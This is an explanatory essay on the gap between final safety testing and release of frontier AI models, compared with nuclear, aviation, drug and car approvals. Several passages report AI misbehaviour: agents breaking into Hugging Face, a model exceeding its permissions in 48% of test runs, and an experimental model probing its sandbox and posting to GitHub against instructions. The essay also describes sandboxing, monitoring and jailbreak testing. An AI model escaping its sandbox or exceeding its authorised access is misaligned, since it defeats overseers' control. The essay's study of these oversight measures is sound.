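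Release dates leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. METR has given the most informative account of those models so far. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express reported that the findings covered three unreleased, codenamed models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

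Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 commercially on 9 November. It is a variant of Model 3, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so it went on sale 40 to 100 days after training ended. METR examined an early version that was better at AI research than the one on sale, so Anthropic probably kept working on the model during that time.

Anthropic's own staff were using the models long before that. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People judge their own productivity poorly, but their answers show that they were doing real work with an unreleased model. METR's chart dates each internal model by when most employees could use it, and Model 4 appears in late September, about when it finished training. So Anthropic can put a new model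 into wide use among its own staff almost at once.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, attributes the public's longer wait to the extra work a public release requires. The company has to build user interfaces and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), arrange secure copies with outside cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for jobs its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. A company can do much of this before the beta closes, but the work still takes staff and computing power away from building the next model. Patel expects the leading companies to postpone public releases for longer as building the next model becomes more valuable to them.

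Business Today, relaying a November Axios report, partly supports the expectation. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that employees worry nobody can reliably control the unreleased models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow future releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost.

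Some finished models never go on sale. METR identified one Anthropic model from 2022 that was still unreleased. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of selling it, used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that was much cheaper to run. Averages over released models leave these cases out, so they make the usual wait look shorter than it is.

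### How far behind are the models on sale?

METR's chart can also be used to estimate how much better the internal models are. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton compared the internal and publicly available models for each day from late February to late September and found that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. The gap rose to 5.4 points when Brinton allowed for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, which left customers with only weaker models.

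Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on this chart at 29 points a year, which turns the gap into time:

5 points ÷ 29 points per year = 0.17 years, or about nine weeks

dprkay's own reading of the chart gives a much smaller gap. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with models that Anthropic sold, and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that each pair began as one model and split into an internal and a public version.

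The two estimates measure different things. Brinton's daily average gives a lot of weight to long delays. If the internal model is 8 points ahead for 100 days, and a new release then cuts the lead to 2 points for the next 100 days, the average lead is 5 points, though it was never 5 points on any day. The public couldn't use Mythos for about half of Brinton's seven months, and it was a large improvement on Anthropic's previous best model, so it probably accounts for much of the average. dprkay compared only versions that appeared at the same time, so the Mythos delay doesn't affect that figure.

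Both figures come from a chart of one company's models that includes few internal ones, and neither measures the time from testing to release. A model can be nine weeks ahead of anything on sale because testers are still examining it, because it is too expensive to serve, or because its owner prefers to keep it private.

The number of weeks that a gap in scores represents also depends on the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At the older pace of about 15 points a year, scores would have risen roughly 2.6 points in nine weeks. A nine-week delay now leaves the public almost twice as far behind, which is one reason Patel gives for worrying about the gap even if it doesn't get longer in calendar time.

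### Two launches on one day

The most striking evidence for very fast releases comes from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's launch came minutes after Anthropic's.

OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex on sale the same day as its rival's announcement, but the model had been in development and testing before then. Both companies published system cards that day, so they had already run their tests and written them up. OpenAI also said that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find faults in the model's own training and to help manage its deployment, which means the model was in use inside the company well before its release.

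The few minutes separated one company's launch from another's. This shows that a developer with a finished model can time its release very precisely, which fits what is known about the technical steps. It doesn't show how long either company tested its model or how long each waited to release it after testing. The same headline would be accurate even if Larch had been ready for a month before its developer opened the service ten minutes after a competitor did.

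### Minor updates

Developers also release new versions often. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later, according to the blog Tech Trenches.

A developer can release models often even if each takes months to prepare, because it can work on several at once. If each model needs 90 days between the end of training and commercial release, and a new one finishes training every 30 days, the company will release about one a month and always have about three in preparation. Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training a month or two apart, fit that pattern. OpenAI released two models 29 days apart, but it could have tested the second for a week, 29 days or three months.

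An update with a minor version number isn't always a small change. Mythos 5.2, for example, had its own system card and its own tests with teams of biologists, as a flagship model would.

The smallest updates don't change the model's weights. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, so the model thought less before answering. The change lasted until 7 April, and Tech Trenches complains that only a notice inside the product mentioned it. Changing a default takes no new files or GPUs, so it could reach customers within minutes of its last test, though that doesn't include the time Anthropic spent testing it. Customers who noticed worse answers had no launch date to connect them with.

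### The dates side by side

Cells are empty where the named sources don't give a date. The first column lists the end of training when a source gives that date instead of the date of the final weights. The Mythos preview is listed under the start of the beta because that is the closest fit.

| Model | Final weights | First internal use | Start of beta | End of beta | Sign-off | First sale | General availability |
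|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | By 14 February 2019, OpenAI | | | | | | 5 November 2019, free, OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, OpenAI | | August 2022, OpenAI | | | 14 March 2023, OpenAI | 14 March 2023, OpenAI |
| o3 | | | After 20 December 2024, OpenAI | | | 16 April 2025, OpenAI | 16 April 2025, OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | | | 5 February 2026, TechCrunch | 5 February 2026, TechCrunch |
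| GPT-5.3-Codex | | | | | | 5 February 2026, TechCrunch | 5 February 2026, TechCrunch |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026, Constantin | Late February 2026, Brinton | 7 April 2026, R&D World | | | | June 2026, Constantin |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | | 3 September 2026, AFP | Due within days, OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | | | | | | | Planned for October 2026, then shelved, Reuters |
| Model 2 | July 2026, The Indian Express | | | | | | |
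| Model 3, sold as Mythos 5.2 | August–September 2026, The Indian Express | | | | | 9 November 2026, Tech Trenches | 9 November 2026, Tech Trenches |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026, The Indian Express | Late September 2026, Brinton | | | | | |

The columns for the end of the beta and for sign-off are empty for every model. Without an end time for the beta, nobody can calculate the gap between testing and release, or confirm or rule out that it was only minutes.

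### Who chooses which dates to publish?

Nearly every date in the table comes from the company that made the model, and companies publish the dates that suit them. A delay can make a developer look responsible, so Amodei had a reason to mention February. Developers have little to gain from announcing that some testers had less than a week, and that fact came from people who spoke to a newspaper anonymously. Launch dates are reliable because customers can check them, but earlier dates are much less reliable. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's recent pause in training, whose planned and actual dates both come from Anthropic. The blogger still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic also disclosed it in its stock market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

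METR's investigation only partly improves on this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing material was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

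Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies also decide whether such an investigation happens at all. The months in which Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training are public because Anthropic let METR investigate and left the dates in the report. No matching dates are available for OpenAI, so comparing the two companies' waiting times would mostly show how much each has disclosed.

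These dates suggest that new flagship models go on general sale weeks or months after training ends. Among models with both dates, Model 3 had the shortest gap, at least 40 days, and GPT-4 took over six months. Some models never go on sale. But developers spend much of this time on further training and safeguards, and testing can be brief, as it was for some of o3's testers. Every row in the table is consistent with release within minutes of the end of testing, provided the developer had already finished the other work.

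Release within minutes of the last test is more believable for a minor update than for a flagship model. New versions can follow one another within a month, and a developer can time a launch to the minute or change a setting without any launch. But this is an inference, because developers publish even fewer dates for minor updates than for major ones.

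## How do power plants, aircraft and medicines get from final tests to service?

A physical product takes time to build, then to test and approve, and then to manufacture in large enough numbers to meet demand. Only the wait after the final tests corresponds to a frontier model's release gap.

### Nuclear power

Georgia Power and its partners recently added two reactors, units 3 and 4, to Plant Vogtle in the US state of Georgia. The expansion took 11 years, according to *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), an analysis by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

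A reactor's last round of tests begins around first criticality, when the nuclear chain reaction first sustains itself. Vogtle Unit 3 reached this point on 6 March 2023, according to Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023). Operators then raised the power in steps, testing the unit at 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. It began feeding the grid on 1 April, reached full power on 29 May and entered commercial operation on 31 July, 147 days after criticality. S&P Global (2023) reported that in June the company postponed the opening to repair a degraded hydrogen seal found during start-up testing.

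Unit 4 took about half as long, 75 days from criticality to commercial operation. It reached criticality on 14 February 2024 and joined the grid on 1 March, according to World Nuclear News' *Grid connection for Vogtle 4*. It entered commercial operation on 29 April, according to Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 4 enters commercial operation* (2024). The two reactors share a design, and the staff had worked through many of unit 3's problems before they started unit 4.

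The regulator's approval came before any of this, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that a new reactor meets the criteria in its licence before the operator may load fuel. For unit 4, the criteria covered 364 inspections, tests and analyses. Georgia Power announced on 20 July 2023 that it had submitted the last of the paperwork, and the NRC published its finding on 28 July. The NRC needed only eight days because the builders had been sending in completion notices as they went along. Larch's reviewers similarly read the testers' reports all summer.

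The NRC had already given its permission, so the company itself could declare when commercial operation began. The company says the unit 3 reactor completed its required start-up tests on 31 July and entered commercial operation the same day.

Unit 3 was also producing electricity well before then, and had generated over 800,000 megawatt-hours by 31 July, about a month's worth at full output. This is closer to a paid preview than to a finished product kept in storage until its release.

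### Aircraft

Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the 787 in March 2003 and first flew it on 15 December 2009, according to FlightGlobal. Test flying lasted well over a year, and FAA crews flew about a quarter of the 4,645 hours. Boeing received certificates from the FAA and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on 26 August 2011, 619 days after the first flight (Boeing, 2011). EASA (2011) noted that an airline cannot take its first delivery without a certificate.

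The Japanese airline All Nippon Airways (ANA) took contractual delivery of the first 787 on 25 September (Boeing, 2011). Passengers first flew on it on 26 October, from Tokyo to Hong Kong, and scheduled flights began on 1 November. Delivery therefore came 30 days after certification, and the first passenger flight came 61 days after certification.

Construction accounts for little of that wait. According to ANA (2011), workers began assembling its first 787 in June 2009, before any 787 had flown, and the aircraft left the hangar in ANA's colours in August 2011. ANA and Boeing did much of their preparation while the regulators were still at work. ANA had been training pilots since April and had tried out the 787 in Japan with Boeing in July.

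That August, the FAA issued a type certificate, which covers the design, and a production certificate, which covers the factory. The factory needs its own approval because later aircraft could differ from the ones the test pilots flew. A copy of an AI model doesn't have this problem, because its weights are identical to the original's.

Production still lagged behind orders when the 787 entered service. On the day of the first passenger flight, ANA had two of the 55 787s it had ordered, and it expected to have 20 by the end of its 2012 fiscal year.

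### Medicines

Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo went on sale in April 2026. It is a useful case because we know the date or length of each stage, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it unusually fast.

The two trials behind the approval each lasted 72 weeks. The larger measured how much weight its 3,127 participants had lost by the end, according to Eli Lilly's *Foundayo™ (orforglipron), Lilly's new oral GLP-1 pill for weight loss, now available* (2026). Hiring more doctors doesn't shorten a trial like that, because it measures the drug's effect over 72 weeks. Adding staff may not shorten some tests of AI models either, as the GPT-4 tester's complaint about shorter testing suggests.

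Review times are much easier to change. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median review time was 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. For novel drugs approved in 2024, the median was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months, and on priority applications within six, but it starts counting 60 days after the application arrives, so a standard applicant waits about a year.

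In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster route, described in its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. A company whose drug serves a national priority can receive a voucher for a review lasting one to two months. The agency approved Foundayo, which had a voucher, on 1 April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before the deadline, according to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). An NME, or new molecular entity, is a drug with a new active ingredient.

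FDA's work on the application probably took longer than 50 days. If the deadline of 20 January 2027 came from the standard ten months plus 60 days, the complete application arrived around 20 January 2026, about ten weeks before approval. According to FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, voucher holders also submit their manufacturing data and proposed labelling at least 60 days before the final part of the application, so reviewers can start before the official review period begins. *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) mentioned questions about whether the programme was as fast as the commissioner claimed. Even so, ten weeks is a small fraction of the usual year.

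The scheme may not last. In November 2026 BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report, based on six anonymous sources, that the FDA had shelved it after the commissioner who created it left. The FDA replied that it was still working on the programme. If Reuters is right, the next pill might wait a year for reasons unrelated to its chemistry or manufacture.

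Eli Lilly (2026) accepted prescriptions for its weight-loss pill as soon as it was approved and planned to begin shipping on 6 April, and by 9 April the pill was on its way to retail pharmacies. It could do this because it had made the pills in advance. Bloomberg's *Lilly Makes Billions of Weight-Loss Pills Before US Approval* (2025) reported the chief executive saying in October 2025 that the company had made billions of doses, before it had applied to the FDA. By the end of the year it held $1.5 billion of pre-launch stock, most of it for this pill, according to Fierce Pharma's *Lilly's prelaunch inventory of oral GLP-1 candidate swells*. A refusal could have made much of that stock worthless, a far larger risk than a developer takes by copying an AI model before approval.

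For most drugs, FDA approval is the last barrier before sales, but a controlled substance also needs a decision from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Citeline's *DEA Delays in Scheduling Are Offsetting FDA’s Improved Decision Making* describes companies that have an approved product but can't sell it until the DEA decides. If the FDA approves COMP360, a psilocybin treatment for depression, the DEA and individual states must still reclassify it before it can be sold, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

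### Like with like

The table includes Larch for comparison. For the 787, the flight tests and the approval overlapped, so one figure covers both.

| | Building | Final tests | Approval | Wait after tests and approval | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle unit 3 | Most of an 11-year project | 147 days | Before the final tests | Under a day | None, one reactor is the whole product |
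| Boeing 787 | Over six years from application to first flight | 619 days | Within the 619 days | 30 days to delivery, 61 to passengers | Two aircraft at first, 55 on order |
| Foundayo | Not comparable | 72 weeks | 50 days by the FDA's count | Orders the same day, planned shipping after five | Stockpiled before approval |
| Larch | Training, before February | 93 days of beta | 7 minutes, including assessment | 3 minutes | Minutes, if GPUs are free |

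The physical products took between a few hours and two months to enter service once tests and approval were over. Larch is faster, but not by enough to show that physical products are slow at this stage and software isn't. Software differs much more from physical products in how it is built and how its output grows. A model has to be trained but not constructed, and increasing its output mostly requires hardware to run more copies. Being software would not shorten a 72-week trial or secure a regulator's approval.

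### The 737 MAX

Software inside a certified aircraft is a better test case, because the aircraft is already built. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when sensor readings indicated the nose was too high. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered it on each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

On 11 March 2019, the FAA said it expected to order a software change to the Boeing 737 MAX no later than April. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March and lifted the grounding about 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

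Writing the first version of the new software took little of that time. Boeing announced on 16 May 2019 that it had finished the update and had flown with it for more than 360 hours, but the FAA didn't clear the aircraft to fly again for another 552 days. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could also push the nose down, and that a crew might take too long to recover. Boeing redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight computers check each other, which meant revisiting much of the safety analysis. FAA pilots didn't fly the certification flights until the end of June 2020. The agency published its proposed changes in August 2020 and gave the public 45 days to comment.

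Besides updating software under the final order, airlines had to move some wiring, test the sensors, train their pilots in simulators and fly each aircraft once without passengers. These jobs account for some of the delay between the FAA's decision and the first US passenger flight, on 29 December. Most of the 20 months before the decision went on finding out whether the new design was safe and persuading the FAA that it was.

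Other regulators decided separately when the MAX could fly again. EASA cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Boeing could have copied the software to every MAX in the world in November 2020, but Chinese airlines still couldn't have flown passengers on the plane.

The MAX is an extreme case. Two crashes had damaged trust in Boeing and in the FAA, which had let Boeing staff do much of the original safety assessment, so both had reason to be slow. A routine aircraft software update takes less than 20 months. But the case shows that a fix can take a long time even when it consists mainly of code.

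### Cars

Car makers can send new software to vehicles over the air. In May 2018 the magazine Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, more than a large pickup truck needed. Tesla sent out an update within days. When the magazine repeated the test, the same car stopped in 133 feet.

Brake failures can kill people, so harm alone doesn't explain why Tesla could act in days and Boeing couldn't. The law also differs. American car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator doesn't have to approve a design or an update before release, but it can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including those in the European Union, a manufacturer must return to the approval authority when an update affects something on which the original approval depended,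 so the same update could reach a car in Texas sooner than one in Germany.

A drawback of the American system is that a safety fix can reach cars before anyone has to establish that it works. The US road safety regulator began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in August 2021 after crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars and fix them with an over-the-air update that added controls to keep drivers attentive. The update was quick to send, but four months later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

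### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators can let software change quickly without giving up approval. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to accept predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The maker submits the plan with the device, describing the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024.

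Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that detects strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner. The plan allows the company to retrain it for other makes, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fresh set of 1,000 scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. A year later, the company retrains the program for a third make. The new version passes the test, finding 97% of the strokes, and can be in hospitals that afternoon. The plan doesn't cover looking for tumours, so the company would have to apply to the FDA again to add that.

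This is the closest a regulated industry comes to release within minutes of the last test. The FDA, like Larch's executives, has made its decision in advance. This works because both the change and the test are narrow enough to describe beforehand. Such a plan would suit a small update to an AI model much better than a new frontier model, which may gain abilities that its developer didn't foresee and so couldn't have written a test for.

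### Does it matter that software can be patched?

One objection is that regulators check aircraft so carefully partly because a fleet is hard to repair. If a part is faulty, airlines have to bring every aircraft into a hangar. An AI developer can send out a patch overnight, so it might be reasonable to test less before release and repair more afterwards.

Software already in service can sometimes be fixed quickly. In November 2025 Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on its A320 family, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. Most of them only had to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours per aircraft, and within about three days fewer than 100 were still waiting. Replacing a physical part on 6,000 aircraft would have taken far longer. But regulators had already approved the earlier version. Boeing had no safe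 earlier version of MCAS to return to, so it had to write a new one and get it approved.

The 787 is a harder case for the objection. The FAA grounded it in January 2013 after two batteries overheated, one of which caught fire. Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box with a vent to the outside, and mechanics had to fit the new parts to about 50 aircraft. The FAA let the 787 fly again in April, a little over three months after grounding it. The MAX took about six times as long to return, even though its remedy was software, so ease of repair didn't decide how long approval took. Nobody had died in the battery incidents, and the steel box was designed to contain a fire even if engineers never found out what had started it. With the MAX, regulators had to satisfy themselves that a complicated control system wouldn't cause a third crash.

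When a failure can kill hundreds of people, regulators worry about the harm a product could do before it is patched, because a patch can't undo that harm. If a chatbot would only give clumsy answers for an afternoon, its developer can reasonably release it first and repair it later. Anthropic didn't take that approach with Claude Mythos. If an attacker had used the model to break into a hospital, they would have kept the stolen records however quickly the company patched it.

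## What do safety tests and sign-off involve, and could they take minutes?

Developers have to find the worst faults before release when a patch can't undo the harm. They run several kinds of test and usually publish the results in a system card on launch day. The cards describe the tests in detail but rarely include how long they took, so most of the known times come from news reports and company announcements.

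### The tests before a flagship release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is more than 70 pages long, describes tests of whether Astra refuses dangerous requests, how it treats users under 18, how often it makes things up, and whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many tests of this kind are automated. One program sends the model prepared requests, and another, often an AI model, grades the answers.

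Other tests give the model tasks to carry out. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sometimes an accident leads to a new test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A computer may be able to run such a test in an hour, but people had to learn from the accident before they could write it.

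Red-teaming by human experts is slower than automated testing because the experts invent new attacks as they go. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind uses both specialist red teams and automated tests. GPT-4's outside testers had six months, while some of o3's had less than a week.

Researchers can test whether a model helps people do harm by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Laboratory work can take much longer because cells need time to grow.

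Testers also attack the safeguards around the model, such as the classifiers that screen its answers and the checks on who can open an account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests measuring how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, how many accounts testers can open without being caught, and how quickly staff repair a newly found jailbreak. To measure the repair time, testers have to find a jailbreak and wait for staff to fix it.

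Outside organisations do some of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, examined Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has since agreed to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study training and internal use, rather than to check a particular release.

### Who signs off?

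At OpenAI, the automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of company leaders. The Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each automated test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. If a model such as Astra stays below those scores, SAG can recommend taking no further action. If the model reaches any of them, SAG can conclude that it has reached the dangerous level, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may involve human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory work.

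A model at the framework's High level also needs a Safeguards Report before release. In it, staff describe how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguard blocks each route, how well it works and what risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". A model can therefore go on sale over SAG's objections. OpenAI's leadership also chooses SAG's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, but under this procedure only the board can reverse it.

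The framework sets no minimum time for any of these steps, and neither the committee nor the board has to vote before a launch. If the chief executive has been following the tests, final approval could take minutes. OpenAI can ask SAG to process a report urgently, but this fast track is for a severe risk that develops suddenly, not for meeting a launch date.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can't become generally available until an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. None of the three companies' procedures requires anyone outside the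 company to sign off.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now requires approval at earlier points too. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company describes three stages and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next:

1. Research. OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. The machines have no live internet connection, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
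2. Internal deployment. Employees use the model for practical work. It may now have access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from a Chinese technology site.
3. External deployment. People and organisations outside OpenAI get the model.

OpenAI relies on different protections as the model moves through these stages. During research, it isn't yet confident that the model is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. Employees can't do much useful work with an isolated model, so once they start using it, OpenAI relies more on alignment, limits built into the surrounding software, and monitoring for leaks or attempts to get round restrictions.

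At each stage, the reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. They need to know how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI calls monitorability. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat. About 28 pages of the Astra card cover monitorability.

SAG "may" review the decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. The wording leaves OpenAI free to decide which cases go that far.

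Only the review before external deployment can fall within the release gap. By then, employees may have used the model for months, and their experience counts as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept looking for ways out of its sandbox and once found a way to post on the public site GitHub despite instructions to use only Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, resumed limited internal use and promised to test models over longer runs.

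OpenAI can stop a model much faster than it can clear one to continue. IT之家 reports that the company has built a "control room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. Its training pause in September lasted 11 days.

The November procedure also includes safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans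 to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A release therefore needs a safety review, but the guidelines don't specify what a safety case for a release should contain.

A safety case for Larch might claim that a beginner couldn't use it to make a nerve agent. The evidence might be that Larch refuses such requests, that a classifier blocks nearly all the dangerous answers it still gives, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Larch's developer could write nearly all of this before the beta ends. If the last day's tests change nothing, the executives can approve it in minutes. But if a tester finds a jailbreak that morning that gets past both the refusals and the classifier, closing accounts is the only safeguard left. Someone then has to decide whether that is enough, which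 they couldn't have done in advance.

### Tests that keep up with frequent updates

A long review is hard to combine with frequent updates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists documents for two updates to its GPT-6 Luna model 22 days apart, on 7 and 29 October 2026. If OpenAI kept that pace and red-teamed each version for six months, about eight newer versions would be out by the time testers finished with one.

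OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Experts also do in-depth reviews to check that these tests measure the right things, but they don't have to repeat this work for every version if the tests keep giving reliable results.

A new version can also reuse existing safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 used largely the same safety measures as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Under the Preparedness Framework, an update needs a new assessment if it might plausibly reach a dangerous level whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. If a model is below the High level, versions made by rounding its weights or giving it a little more training ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

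Developers can reuse the tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the 7 October updates, lists many of the same tests as the Astra card, including tests of jailbreaks, invented facts and what a model tells its user when a search tool is broken. OpenAI could use existing software for much of this work.

The best argument for automated testing is that the developer can put the same questions to every version, so a change in the score probably comes from a change in the model. People get tired and grade differently from one week to the next. They also couldn't read 54,000 coding tasks before every release, but a computer can process them overnight.

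### How many tests fit into an hour and a half?

How long the automated tests must run depends partly on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. Suppose testers run Larch n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

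When p is small, the solution is close to a simple rule:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose the developer wants the bound to be 1 in 100,000:

3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 trials

If each trial takes ten minutes and the developer can run 30,000 at a time:

300,000 ÷ 30,000 = 10 rounds

10 rounds × 10 minutes = 100 minutes

Each of the 300,000 trials takes ten minutes, so running them one at a time would take nearly six years. Running them all at once, with enough hardware, would still take ten minutes.

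Real tasks can take longer. OpenAI reports that Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Ten consecutive rounds of such trials would take about 6 hours and 40 minutes.

If a popular model gets 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure, which would take 69 days on the same hardware. Whether the extra testing is worth doing depends on how harmful the failure is, since 1,000 wrong recipes a day would be tolerable but 1,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would not.

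The same rule applies to Astra's score of 0% on the test that followed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 10,000 runs, the upper bound would be 0.03%.

One failure in Larch's 300,000 trials would raise the bound only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.6 in 100,000, but somebody would have to read the failed run and work out whether it was harmless or the first sign of something serious.

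The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Testers might write 300 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times with small changes in wording. If Larch's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they have effectively tested only 300 situations, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. Running more copies won't fix this, so somebody has to think of new scenarios.

### Work that more machines can't shorten

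Using more machines lets a developer run more copies of a week-long test at once, but each copy still takes a week. Adding machines also wouldn't shorten the longer runs that OpenAI promised after its July incident.

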